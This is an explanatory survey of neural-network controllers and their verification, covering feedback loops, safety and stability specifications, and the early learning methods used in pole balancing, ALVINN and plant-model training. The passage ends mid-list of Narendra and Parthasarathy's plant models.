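# Neural-network controllers from shallow to deep, and why they became harder to verify

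## What is a neural-network controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A neural-network controller is a program that uses a neural network to steer a machine or an industrial process. At regular intervals it takes in measurements of the machine's condition and computes the next command. An engineer writes a conventional controller as an explicit formula or a set of rules. In a neural-network controller, the formula has a fixed general shape with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) dates the first work on such controllers to the 1960s and describes a surge of interest in the 1980s and 1990s, above all for nonlinear machines. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann) describes a move since then from shallow networks to deep ones. Such controllers now fly drones,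 drive vehicles and move legged robots, according to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). Errors in these machines can injure people, so researchers try to verify the controllers, which means proving in advance that they will behave correctly.

### Plant, controller and feedback

Control engineers call the machine or process under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the command, or control input, determines what the plant does next. *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (Nguyen and Widrow, 1990) simulates a trailer truck backing up to a loading dock. The state consists of the angles of the cab and the trailer and the two coordinates of the trailer's rear end. The command is a steering signal between −1 (hard right) and +1 (hard left). At each time step, the truck backs up by a small fixed distance.

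Write x(k) for the state at step k, u(k) for the control input, P for the rule that the plant follows and N for the network. Then

x(k+1) = P(x(k), u(k))

u(k) = N(x(k))

In feedback, each command changes the state, and the controller computes its next command from the new state. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, x(k+1) = P(x(k), N(x(k))), in which each state determines the next. The sequence of states from a given start is a trajectory. Schilling and Zimmermann call the plant and network together a neural-network control system; other papers call them a neural feedback system or a neural feedback loop.

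Real plants move continuously, while a digital controller acts at intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition among verification tools, describes its plants with differential equations. In its cruise-control problem, the network computes a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the rule P stands for the plant's motion over that interval.

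How hard it is to design a controller by hand depends mostly on the plant P. A linear plant has the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with fixed matrices A and B, and its theory is very well developed. Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, attribute this to the fact that its problems reduce to n linear equations in n unknowns. Nonlinear plants have no such reduction. Narendra and Parthasarathy wrote that engineers mostly had to establish the stability of nonlinear plants one system at a time, and that large classes of them had no design procedure that secured stability, robustness and a good response together. Engineers usually picked several operating points, approximated the plant near each with a linear model, and built a controller from the models. Nguyen and Widrow judged that this took a lot of computation and design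 effort. In their truck example, a linear model replaces the sine of the angle between cab and trailer with the angle itself, which is accurate only while the angle is small, and a jackknifed truck is far outside that range. A neural network is a nonlinear formula, so one network can control both a jackknifed truck and a straight one, and training replaces the engineer's design work by hand.

### Units, layers and training

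A feedforward network consists of simple units in layers, and signals pass through it in one direction only. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Nguyen and Widrow used tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. Many present-day networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink. The layers between the inputs and the output layer are the hidden layers. A network with L of them computes

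h(0) = x

h(i) = σ(W(i)h(i−1) + b(i)) for i = 1, …, L

N(x) = W(L+1)h(L) + b(L+1)

where h(i) lists the outputs of hidden layer i, W(i) is the matrix of its weights, b(i) lists its biases, and σ applies the activation function to each entry. Without σ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula, however many layers it had. The output layer is usually linear, as in the last line, though Nguyen and Widrow put a tanh there too, which keeps the steering signal within its range.

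Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The standard measure of error, J, is the average squared difference between the desired and actual outputs. Gradient descent replaces each weight w with w − η∂J/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation finds the derivatives by working backwards from the output layer. An output unit's error is the difference between its desired and actual output, multiplied by the slope of its activation function at that point. To find a hidden unit's error, backpropagation multiplies the error of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own activation function. Each weight then changes in proportion to its unit's error times the signal that came in through that weight. Control adds a difficulty because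 the designer knows where the truck should end up but seldom knows the right steering signal for each step on the way.

Papers count layers differently, which matters when comparing old controllers with new ones. Nguyen and Widrow call their truck controller a two-layer network because they count the output layer. It has one hidden layer of 25 units and a single output unit, which produces the steering signal. Narendra and Parthasarathy also count the output layer, so their "three layer" network has two hidden layers. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers. Schilling and Zimmermann note in a footnote that a network with only one hidden layer does not usually count as deep, so "shallow" will mean one hidden layer, or loosely one or two small ones, and "deep" will mean several.

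Depth is also different from size. In a problem set by Sasaki and colleagues, the controller for a simple model of a car has one hidden layer of 500 units. The aircraft collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS uses networks with five hidden layers of 20 units each, so each network is deeper than the car controller but has only a fifth as many hidden units.

### Safety, goals and stability

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, which engineers call a specification. A safety specification defines a set of bad states that the closed loop must never enter. In the cruise-control problem of Sasaki and colleagues, a car follows another at a speed of about 30, and the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The required gap is about 52 at the starting speed, and the cars start between 79 and 100 apart. A proof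 must cover every combination of starting positions and speeds within the ranges given in the specification.

Other specifications require the loop to reach a goal. In one benchmark, a cart on a spring is controlled by a rotating weight inside it. Within five seconds, the controller must bring the cart's position between −0.1 and 0.2 and its velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 at the same moment. Akinwande and colleagues define reach and avoid properties for a loop that runs for T steps from a set I of starting states. The reach property holds if every trajectory from I is inside the goal set at some step up to T. The avoid property holds if no trajectory from I is inside the unsafe set at any step up to T. Neither property implies the other. For example, a truck that never moves avoids obstacles but doesn't reach the dock.

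Stability concerns the long run. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop keeps once it is there, such as a cart at rest in the middle of its track. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The classical way to prove this goes back to the 1892 dissertation of Aleksandr Lyapunov. As *Constructive Lyapunov Functions via Topology-Preserving Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Lyapunov found that one can establish stability without solving the equations of motion, by means of an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps. Let g(x) = P(x, N(x)) be the closed loop and x* its equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

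V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, picture V as a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. The state moves down the bowl and never crosses a contour line outwards. A Lyapunov function can therefore also prove safety. If the conditions hold everywhere inside a contour line and no bad state lies inside it, a trajectory that starts there will never reach a bad state. Finding V is hard. Classical theorems guarantee that suitable functions exist but don't show how to construct them, and Fu and colleagues point out that there is still no universal algorithm for doing so.

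### Testing and proof

Running a controller successfully many times does not prove that it meets its specification, because a specification usually covers infinitely many starting states and a test covers only finitely many. A state that leads to a crash may lie between two that do not. Nguyen and Widrow tested their trained truck from a variety of starting positions, including some not used in training, and it backed up successfully each time. They listed a proof of robustness among the tasks for future research.

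Tests are still good at finding faults. CORA, one of the tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, starts most problems by simulating random runs. If a run breaks the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a rigorous computation, because ordinary simulation isn't guaranteed to be correct. If no run does, CORA tries to prove that the specification holds.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the specification holds for every state in the given set. Much of it uses the reachable set, which Everett defines as all the states that the closed loop could enter in some interval of time. If the reachable set contains no bad state, the loop is safe over that interval. Computing this set exactly is often too slow, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (a box, for instance) that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If the box contains no bad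 state, the loop is safe over that interval, but if it does contain one, the loop may be unsafe or the box may just be too big.

*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, calls a verification method sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Over-approximation is sound but incomplete, so for some true properties it returns "don't know". Accordingly, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". According to Akinwande and colleagues, the leading tools recover completeness by branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one. This can take a great many cases, and if a complete method runs out of time, the property remains undecided, as it can with an incomplete method.

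Any such proof concerns the plant as the equations describe it. Everett warns that the models engineers use in design usually differ from the systems they deploy.

### The network alone and the whole loop

Open-loop verification proves a property of the network alone, for a single pass from inputs to outputs. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and plant as they interact over many steps. The best-known example of the difference is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn away from an intruder. Its designers computed a large table of advice, which 45 deep ReLU networks compress by a factor of 1000. Researchers have often checked that the networks command a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can prove this by analyzing a single pass through a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early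 Prototype is Unsafe*, argue that such properties do not prove the aircraft safe, because its safety depends on how it responds to the turn command and on the advice the networks give each second afterward.

Bak and Tran therefore added the aircraft's motion to the problem. An advisory changes the heading by 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and a near mid-air collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They started from the collision states and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any path led back to a starting point beyond the system's operating range of 60,760 feet. They found collisions even though they favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid,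 and only under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

Open-loop and closed-loop verification have become separate fields with separate competitions. VNN-COMP covers networks in isolation, while the competition run by Sasaki and colleagues covers closed-loop systems and had four tools and twelve problems in 2026. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in automated drug delivery, open-loop tools cannot show that a control system stays safe over time, and closed-loop tools that propagate reachable sets can show this only for a finite time, because their approximation errors build up from step to step.

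Both limits can be avoided. The Lyapunov condition V(g(x)) < V(x) involves only one step of the loop, but if it holds for all the relevant states, it guarantees the loop's behaviour for unlimited time. *Vancomycert* also describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a proof that the plant stays safe under any controller whose commands stay within certain bounds. An open-loop check that the network's commands stay within those bounds is then enough to show that the plant stays safe. This method still requires reasoning about the plant, but only in the earlier proof.

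### A system small enough to check by hand

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show all of this:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

With no control, u(k) = 0, the state grows by a fifth at every step. From a start at 1 it passes 6 after ten steps, so the plant is unstable. Let the controller be

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is a network with one hidden layer of two units, one for each ReLU, and all its biases are zero. If x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so u = −x. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) equals −x, so again u = −x. At x = 0 both units give zero. The controller thus equals u = −x everywhere, although a tool that bounds the two units one at a time can miss this. The closed loop is

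x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k) = 0.2x(k)

If the state starts at 1, it moves to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. Every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range, which is a safety property. Every such trajectory also comes within 0.01 of zero in three steps, which is a reach property. The function V(x) = x² proves stability because each step multiplies V by 0.04.

One open-loop property of the same network is that inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −1 and 1, with the opposite sign whenever the input is nonzero. If we connect the network to a different plant, x(k+1) = 3x(k) + u(k), this property still holds because the network has not changed. But the closed loop is now x(k+1) = 2x(k), so the state doubles at every step.

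## How did the first networks learn control by imitation and by trial and error?

The small controller at the end of the last section had weights picked by hand. To find weights itself, a training procedure needs evidence of which commands are good. From the 1960s to about 1990, researchers often took this evidence from a teacher who could already control the plant or from the plant's failures, and neither method needs equations for the plant.

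Most of this work used the same test problem, balancing a pole hinged to a cart on a short, straight track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright without running the cart into either end of the track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An upright pole is in equilibrium, but any small tilt grows unless the controller corrects it. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, compares the task to walking on two legs and to aiming a rocket thruster. Most versions use what engineers call bang-bang control, in which the push has a fixed strength and can't be zero, so the controller chooses only its direction.

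### One unit that copies a teacher

The first neural pole balancers used a single unit called the Adaline, short for "adaptive linear element". Bernard Widrow and his students at Stanford developed it around 1960. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a hard threshold:

s = w0 + w1x1 + … + wnxn

u = +1 if s is zero or more, and −1 if s is negative

Here x1 to xn are the inputs and w0 sets the threshold. An Adaline has no hidden layer, so its depth is zero. An early version was a circuit in which sixteen switches supplied the inputs and potentiometer settings held the weights.

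Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, explain the rule that trains it, the least-mean-squares or LMS rule of 1960. For each example, the trainer supplies the desired output d, which is +1 or −1. The rule then measures the error of the sum, before the threshold: ε = d − s. Measuring the error after the threshold would leave gradient descent with nothing to work on, because the graph of the threshold is flat everywhere except at its jump. The squared error ε² does have a slope, −2εxi for the weight wi, so a gradient step is

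wi ← wi + 2ηεxi

where η is the step size. Suppose the desired output is +1 and the sum is 0.4. The error is 0.6, and every weight with a positive input goes up a little. If the sum is 1.8, the output is already right, but the error is −0.8 and the rule lowers those weights anyway. LMS therefore moves towards the weights with the smallest total squared error, which aren't always the weights with the fewest wrong outputs.

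Widrow (1964) turned this unit into a controller by treating control as pattern recognition. If the inputs represent the plant's state as a pattern, learning to make control decisions is the same task as learning to classify patterns. Widrow and F. W. Smith applied the idea to pole balancing in *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* (1964). In this task, every state belongs to one of two classes, "push left" or "push right".

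The first networks learned by imitating a controller that already worked. According to *Control Applications of Neural Nets*, a set of lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, the Adaline received the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity while the other controller was running. Training then adjusted the Adaline until it produced the appropriate force for each state. With one input for each reading, an Adaline needs only five adjustable weights, including the threshold. Trainable systems of this sort have also balanced a physical broom in the laboratory in real time.

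Training a network to copy a teacher that already does the task well is useful when the teacher is a person who cannot write down the rules for it, or when the network has to work from different sensors.

A single Adaline can copy only some control rules. The states at which its sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three), and all the states on one side get the same command. For two inputs that are each either +1 or −1, Widrow and Lehr count 16 possible rules for assigning an output to each input pattern, of which an Adaline can carry out 14. One of the two exceptions outputs +1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. A single Adaline that receives only two readings therefore cannot control a plant that needs a push to the right whenever the readings have the same sign and to the left whenever they have opposite signs. With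 many inputs, an Adaline can carry out only a small fraction of the possible rules.

Pole balancing is within this limit, even with very poor sensors. Tolat and Widrow (1988), in *An Adaptive "Broom Balancer" with Visual Inputs*, replaced the four readings with crude pictures of the cart and pole. According to the Harvey Mudd slides, each picture measured 5 by 11 pixels, and the Adaline received two at a time, taken 100 milliseconds apart. One picture shows where the cart and pole are, and the change between two pictures shows how fast they are moving. Two pictures of 55 pixels make 110 inputs, so the Adaline had 110 weights and a threshold. It trained on 4,225 pairs of pictures, each labeled with the direction but not the size of a teacher's force. After 1,000 training cycles the error was 3.4%, low enough to keep the pole from falling in simulation.

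A linear unit can compute a cart's position and velocity from pixels. Suppose the pixel that marks the cart has the value 1 and all the others are 0. If we multiply each pixel by its column number and add up the results, we get the cart's position. If we then subtract the same sum for the picture taken a tenth of a second earlier, we get the distance the cart has moved, which is proportional to its velocity. Both results are weighted sums of pixels, so a control rule that is linear in position and velocity is also linear in the pixels.

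The size of the training set also shows how regular the task is. Widrow and Lehr cite two 1964 dissertations, by T. M. Cover and R. J. Brown, which found that an Adaline can learn about twice as many patterns as it has weights if the patterns and the desired outputs are random. For 111 weights, that is about 222 patterns. Tolat and Widrow trained theirs on 19 times as many and still got a low error. This was possible because the correct pushes are far from random; similar states mostly need the same push, and a nearly flat boundary separates the two classes. The same regularity allowed the Adaline to balance the pole from states outside its training set, which covered only a fraction of the possible states.

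A classifier in a control loop was harder to analyze than the same classifier on its own. Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, noted that the convergence of threshold units is fairly simple to establish in pattern recognition, where the examples don't depend on what the unit does. Inside a loop, the unit's commands help to determine which states it meets next, so it has to learn about its environment while controlling it. The feedback on its performance is also "relative and global", meaning that it compares overall results without identifying the faulty command. These difficulties concern units whose weights are still changing, so they don't carry over directly to a finished controller, but they do show that feedback made analysis difficult even in units with no hidden layer.

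### Learning from failure alone

A network can't learn by imitation when nobody can supply the right commands. In the mid-1960s Widrow devised a "punish/reward" method for such cases, which he later described as learning with a critic. A teacher gives the correct answer for each example, whereas a critic only indicates how well things are going. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, thought a critic was more practical for engineers, since a teacher usually requires more information than an engineering system can provide. Learning from a critic's feedback is now called reinforcement learning.

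An early example is BOXES, which Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published in 1968. They divided the range of each of the four state variables into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals is a box that stores one command, left or right. Politis and Licata describe the procedure as follows. The commands are random at first. When the state enters a box, the cart receives the push stored there, and a clock in the box starts. When the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track, the clocks show how long the system lasted after entering each box. BOXES then reverses the command in every box the state entered and tries again. Once a box has a time for both commands, it keeps the command with the longer time.

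In a simulation of this scheme, the cart and pole lasted an average of 4,000 steps after about 100 trials. However, the scheme learns only when it fails, so its learning slows as it improves.

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) kept the boxes and replaced the clocks with two adaptive units. The action unit chooses the push. The evaluation unit, or critic, learns to predict failure, so the action unit can learn from every step, not only the last. The only outside signal, r, is −1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise.

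Each unit has one weight for every box. Let wi be the action unit's weight for box i and vi the critic's. If the state is in box i at time t, the push is

u(t) = +1 if wi + noise is zero or more, and −1 otherwise

and the critic's prediction p(t) is simply vi. All the weights start at zero, so at first the noise alone determines the pushes. As wi moves away from zero, the noise changes the push in that box less and less often. The critic turns the rare failure signal into a signal for every step:

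r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1)

where γ is a constant no greater than 1. Suppose γ is 1 and the state moves from a box with a prediction of −0.8 to a box with a prediction of −0.3. The pole hasn't fallen, so r is zero, but r̂ is +0.5 because failure has become a more distant prospect. At a failure there is no further prediction to add, and r̂ is −1 − p(t−1). If the critic had predicted −1, the failure was fully expected and r̂ is zero. If it had predicted 0, r̂ is −1.

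Both units then change their weights in proportion to r̂:

wi ← wi + αr̂(t)ei(t)

vi ← vi + δr̂(t)ci(t)

The constants α and δ set the speed of learning. The trace ci(t) records how recently the state was in box i, and ei(t) also records the sign of the push made there. Both traces fade by a fixed factor at each step. A positive r̂ makes the recent pushes more likely in their boxes, with the largest increase for the latest push, and a negative r̂ makes them less likely. Over many trials, predictions of failure spread backwards from the failures to the boxes that tend to precede them. Each new trial clears the traces but keeps the weights.

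Barto (1995) credits the critic's learning rule to Sutton, who later developed it into a class of algorithms called temporal difference methods. Barto traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The pairing of a unit that acts with a unit that evaluates became known as the actor-critic architecture, and its inventors reviewed its history in *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

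In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used 162 boxes for this controller, so its two units had 162 weights each, or 324 in total. It typically took about 70 trials to keep the pole up for 10,000 steps of a fiftieth of a second (about 3.3 minutes), which counted as success. After training, with the noise switched off, the whole controller can be written as a table of 162 entries, each "left" or "right", so checking it by itself is trivial. Finding out whether the pole stays up still requires analysing how the cart and pole move from box to box.

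All of these results came from simulations. Politis and Licata programmed the controller independently and found an error in the original program. Correcting it made learning impossible because the pole hit its limit within a single sampling interval, so they lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 meters. In a typical run, the controller then succeeded on the 28th trial. A pole 40 times as long falls roughly six times more slowly. Their result confirms that the learning rule works, but on a much easier plant, so the 28 trials aren't comparable with the 70 that Selfridge and colleagues needed for a one-meter pole. The best evidence that the method did not depend on a quirk of one program came later, from hardware. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) had the 1983 controller learn on a real pendulum, and its performance improved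 as it learned. They believed this was the first such experiment in real time.

Selfridge and colleagues also changed the plant after training. When they made the pole ten times heavier, the trained controller recovered after an average of 20 more failures, whereas a new controller needed 86 to learn to balance the heavy pole. But the trained controller had already failed 68 times on the light pole, so the total was about the same. Prior training helped more when the pole was two-thirds as long and as heavy as the original. A new controller failed 119 times on this pole, while one trained first on the full-size pole failed 67 times there and then 6 times on the shorter one. The largest gain came from shortening the track in stages from 4.8 meters to 2, which took 82 failures in all instead of more than 250.

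Other changes showed how closely a learned controller fits the system it controls and the way it is scored. Selfridge and colleagues simulated a tilted track by making the push stronger in one direction than in the other. A controller trained for one tilt did not work well for the opposite tilt, and one set of weights could handle both only after several rounds of retraining. In another test, they added a small penalty for keeping the pole within one degree of vertical, and the share of time it spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced that share further, but the cart then hit the ends of the track more often because the penalty for a crash was now smaller relative to the penalty for staying upright.

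### What a hidden layer added

These controllers relied heavily on boxes that people had designed to divide up the states. A hidden layer could instead learn a useful division. In the 1960s, Widrow's laboratory found no rule for training several adaptive layers and turned to signal processing. Paul Werbos developed backpropagation in 1971, but it remained almost unknown until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in the mid-1980s.

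Charles Anderson, one of the inventors of the 1983 controller, soon applied multilayer networks to control. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) reviewed the ways to train hidden units. In a paper the following year, he applied this work to balancing the pole. He removed the boxes and fed the four state variables, rescaled, directly to the networks along with a constant input. The action network and the evaluation network each had five hidden units with S-shaped activation functions. Each network had 35 weights: 25 from the inputs to the hidden layer, 5 from the hidden layer to the output, and 5 directly from the inputs to the output. The two networks therefore had 70 weights in total.

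The action network computed a probability p of pushing right, then chose the push at random with that probability. Its weights changed in proportion to r̂ times (q − p), where q is 1 for a push to the right and 0 for a push to the left, so an unlikely push changed them more than a likely one. If p was 0.9, a push to the left changed the weights nine times as much as a push to the right for the same r̂. The hidden units learned by a variant of backpropagation that used only the sign, not the size, of each unit's outgoing weight.

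Anderson compared these networks with a version that had no hidden units and only 5 weights per network, running each version ten times in simulation for 500,000 steps per run. Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps per trial. The version without hidden units kept it up for about 16 steps by the end of a run, after 27,000 failures. The version with hidden units failed about 8,000 times and averaged 120,000 steps per trial by the end.

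Anderson's analysis of the trained pole-balancing networks suggests that the hidden units mattered for learning to control the pole but hardly at all for the finished controller. Within the 12 degrees of tilt that he allowed, a linear function of the state is enough to choose the right push. The critic needs a nonlinear function, because the danger is high when the pole is falling to either side and low in between, while a linear function keeps rising or falling in any one direction. The critic's hidden units learned to detect a pole falling to one side, which gave its predictions the necessary shape. In the action network, the hidden unit that Anderson examined had no significant effect by the end of training, because the direct connections had taken over its role.

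Without the boxes, Anderson's networks had about a fifth as many weights as the 1983 controller, but they failed thousands of times before they succeeded, while the older controller had needed about 70 trials. The comparison is rough because Anderson started each trial from a random state, while Selfridge and colleagues started with a still, upright pole. Even so, the gap suggests that the boxes had contained a lot of knowledge about the task.

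### Learning to drive from a person

Backpropagation also extended what a network could learn from a teacher. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, a modified Chevy van, using input from a video camera and a laser rangefinder. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that ALVINN could learn to drive in under five minutes from a human driver's responses. It drove at up to 20 miles per hour on paved and unpaved single-lane roads, on multilane roads with and without lines, and among obstacles on and off the road.

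ALVINN used the same principle that Widrow had used for the pole, with a person as the teacher and sensor images as the state. Much deeper driving networks later learned from human drivers in the same way. ALVINN's task was much messier than learning from Tolat and Widrow's simulated pictures, because the same steering command can go with very different images, depending on the road surface, the lines and what is beside the road. Pomerleau therefore made training so fast that the network could learn a new kind of road from a few minutes of driving on it.

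Driving also exposes a weakness of imitation that a low training error can hide. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the examples show the van there. The network's small steering errors move the van away from the middle, into positions for which it has few or no examples. Its next command may then be worse, and the van may drift further. To learn how to recover, a network needs images of the road from a badly placed van, paired with the steering that would bring the van back. The driver can provide these examples by swerving on purpose, or a program can shift the recorded images sideways and correct the steering to match.

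A controller that learns by trial and error doesn't have this gap in its experience, because it makes the mistakes itself. About 70 failures are acceptable when the task is balancing a simulated pole, but 70 crashes would be unacceptable in training a controller to drive a van.

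## How did networks learn control through a model of the plant?

Imitation requires a teacher, and a controller that learns by trial and error must fail many times. In the late 1980s several groups instead trained controllers using a model of how the plant responds to commands.

Such a model is useful when the designer knows the goal but not the right commands. Suppose a network computes the joint angles of a robot arm, and the hand ends up five centimeters to the left of its target. Backpropagation requires the error in the network's outputs, the joint angles, but the five centimeters are an error in the plant's output. Converting the hand's error into errors in the angles requires knowing how the hand would have moved if each angle had been slightly different. Jordan and Jacobs (1989), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, call the coordinates of the task "distal"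 and those of the controller "proximal". They point out that engineers often don't know the relationship between the two in advance, and that even a known relationship may be hard to invert.

### Learning the plant's inverse

One approach is to train a network to act as the plant's inverse. If the plant turns a command u into an output y, the inverse turns a desired output d into the command that produces it. *A Multilayered Neural Network Controller* (Psaltis, Sideris and Yamamura, 1988) proposed three ways to train such a network.

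In general learning, the trainer applies many commands to the plant, records the outputs, and trains the network to work out each command from its output. The error is the difference between the network's command and the one applied, so ordinary backpropagation can reduce it. After training, the network receives a desired output in place of a recorded one. This works if the desired output is close to some of the recorded ones, but the trainer doesn't yet know which commands produce such outputs. The examples therefore have to cover the plant's whole range, including responses that the task never requires.

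The method can also fail when two commands produce the same output. If the plant is y = u², the commands 1 and −1 both give 1, so the training set contains both as correct answers for y = 1. Training that minimizes the squared error leads the network to their average, 0, which produces an output of 0 instead of 1. A robot arm has the same problem if it can reach a point with its elbow bent either way.

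In indirect learning, the network turns a desired output d into a command u, the plant responds with y, and a copy of the network turns y into a second command t. Training reduces the difference between u and t. The two commands agree when y equals d, but they can also agree when it doesn't. In simulations with a simple plant, Psaltis and colleagues found that the network tended to give the same command for every desired output. The plant then always gave the same output, the copy turned that output into the same command, and the difference was zero.

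Specialized learning uses the output error itself. Psaltis and colleagues treat the plant as an extra layer on top of the network, with weights that training cannot change, and pass the error back through it:

δi = Σj (dj − yj) ∂yj/∂ui

Here δi is the error that backpropagation assigns to command i, and ∂yj/∂ui is the rate at which the plant's output j changes with that command. If the trainer has no equations for the plant, they can estimate these derivatives by changing each command slightly and measuring the result, or by comparing successive trials.

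For the plant y = u², the derivative is 2u. If d is 1 and the network gives the command 0.5, the output is 0.25 and δ is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so training raises the command towards 1. If the network gives −0.5, δ is −0.75 and training lowers the command towards −1. Both 1 and −1 are correct commands, and training moves towards the nearer one instead of averaging them.

Psaltis and colleagues tried general and specialized learning on a plant that converts polar coordinates into Cartesian ones. The controller, with ten hidden units, had to learn the reverse conversion. After 1,000 passes of general learning over a grid of ten points, the error was low at and around those points, but further passes increased it in some other regions. Specialized learning could train the network on nine points inside the region that mattered. In one comparison, ten passes of general learning followed by specialized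 learning seemed to have an advantage, but the researchers couldn't find conditions under which the combination was consistently better. Their plant was also easy because each output depends only on the present command. With a truck or a pole, the trainer has to judge a command by what happens many steps later.

Maeda and De Figueiredo, in *Learning Rules for Neuro-Controller via Simultaneous Perturbation*, later trained a neural controller without using the plant's derivatives. Their method changes all the weights at once by small random amounts and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the overall error. Each trial measures the slope in only one random direction, so the estimate is rough. They demonstrated the method in simulations of a two-link arm and of a nonlinear plant that had to follow a given course.

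### A forward model that carries the error back

Measuring derivatives on the plant itself takes extra trials at every operating point. These trials can be avoided with a forward model, a second network that learns to predict the plant's response from the state and the command. Training data are plentiful because every command the plant carries out supplies an example with a known answer. A forward model also avoids the ambiguity of the inverse, since a given command in a given state normally has only one result.

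To train the controller, engineers let it issue a command and subtract the plant's actual output from the desired output. Backpropagation carries this error through the forward model, whose weights stay fixed, to compute an error for the command. It then carries the command error into the controller, whose weights are adjusted. The forward model needs to capture only roughly how the plant's output changes with the command, because the output error is measured on the plant.

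Michael Jordan first used forward models for transformations such as the one from joint angles to hand position, and then, with David Rumelhart, for plants whose state changes from step to step. Such a model depends only on the plant, so the trainer can often complete it before starting on the controller. Jordan and Jacobs took on a harder case, where the quantity to predict depends on the future course of the closed loop. For example, how long a pole will stay up depends on all the future pushes. Training the controller therefore changes the correct prediction, so the two networks can't learn in separate phases. The trainer also can't get the data for the model just by observing the plant's present state or output.

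In *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* (1991), Brody traced a weakness of this design to redundant inputs. The forward model receives both the state and the command, but the controller computes the command from the state, so the model can predict accurately and still have the wrong slope with respect to the command. Suppose the true outcome is s + u, where s is the state and u is the command, and the controller always gives u = −s/2. Every outcome in the data then equals s/2, or −u. A model that learned the formula −u would fit the data perfectly, but its output would fall as u rises, while the true outcome would increase. The model would therefore push the controller in the wrong direction. Brody added another model that cancels the redundancy, and the controller learned to balance a pole on a cart about 50 to 100 times faster.

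### Following a reference model

Narendra and Parthasarathy started from adaptive control, which adjusts a controller automatically when the plant's parameters are unknown. By 1980, researchers had proved that certain adjustment rules keep the whole system stable if the plant is linear and the designer knows some things about it in advance. Narendra and Parthasarathy kept the structure of these schemes but replaced the linear formulas with neural networks, for which no comparable proofs existed yet.

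The designer specifies the desired behavior with a reference model, a simple stable system such as

ym(k+1) = 0.6ym(k) + r(k)

where r(k) is a signal from outside, for instance from an operator. The controller must choose inputs u(k) that make the plant's output y(k) follow ym(k). A direct scheme would adjust the controller's weights from the difference between the two outputs. Narendra and Parthasarathy wrote that no method for this was available, because the unknown nonlinear plant lies between the controller and the error. They used an indirect scheme instead, which identifies the plant with neural networks and derives the controller from the result.

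Their schemes work from measured inputs and outputs instead of the full state. Write Y(k) for the latest n outputs, y(k) to y(k−n+1), and U(k) for the latest m inputs, u(k) to u(k−m+1). For plants with one input and one output, they proposed four models:

Model I: y(k+1) = α0y(k) + … + αn−1y(k−n+1) + g(U(k))

Model II: y(k+1) = f(Y(k)) + β0u(k) + … + βm−1u(k−m+1)

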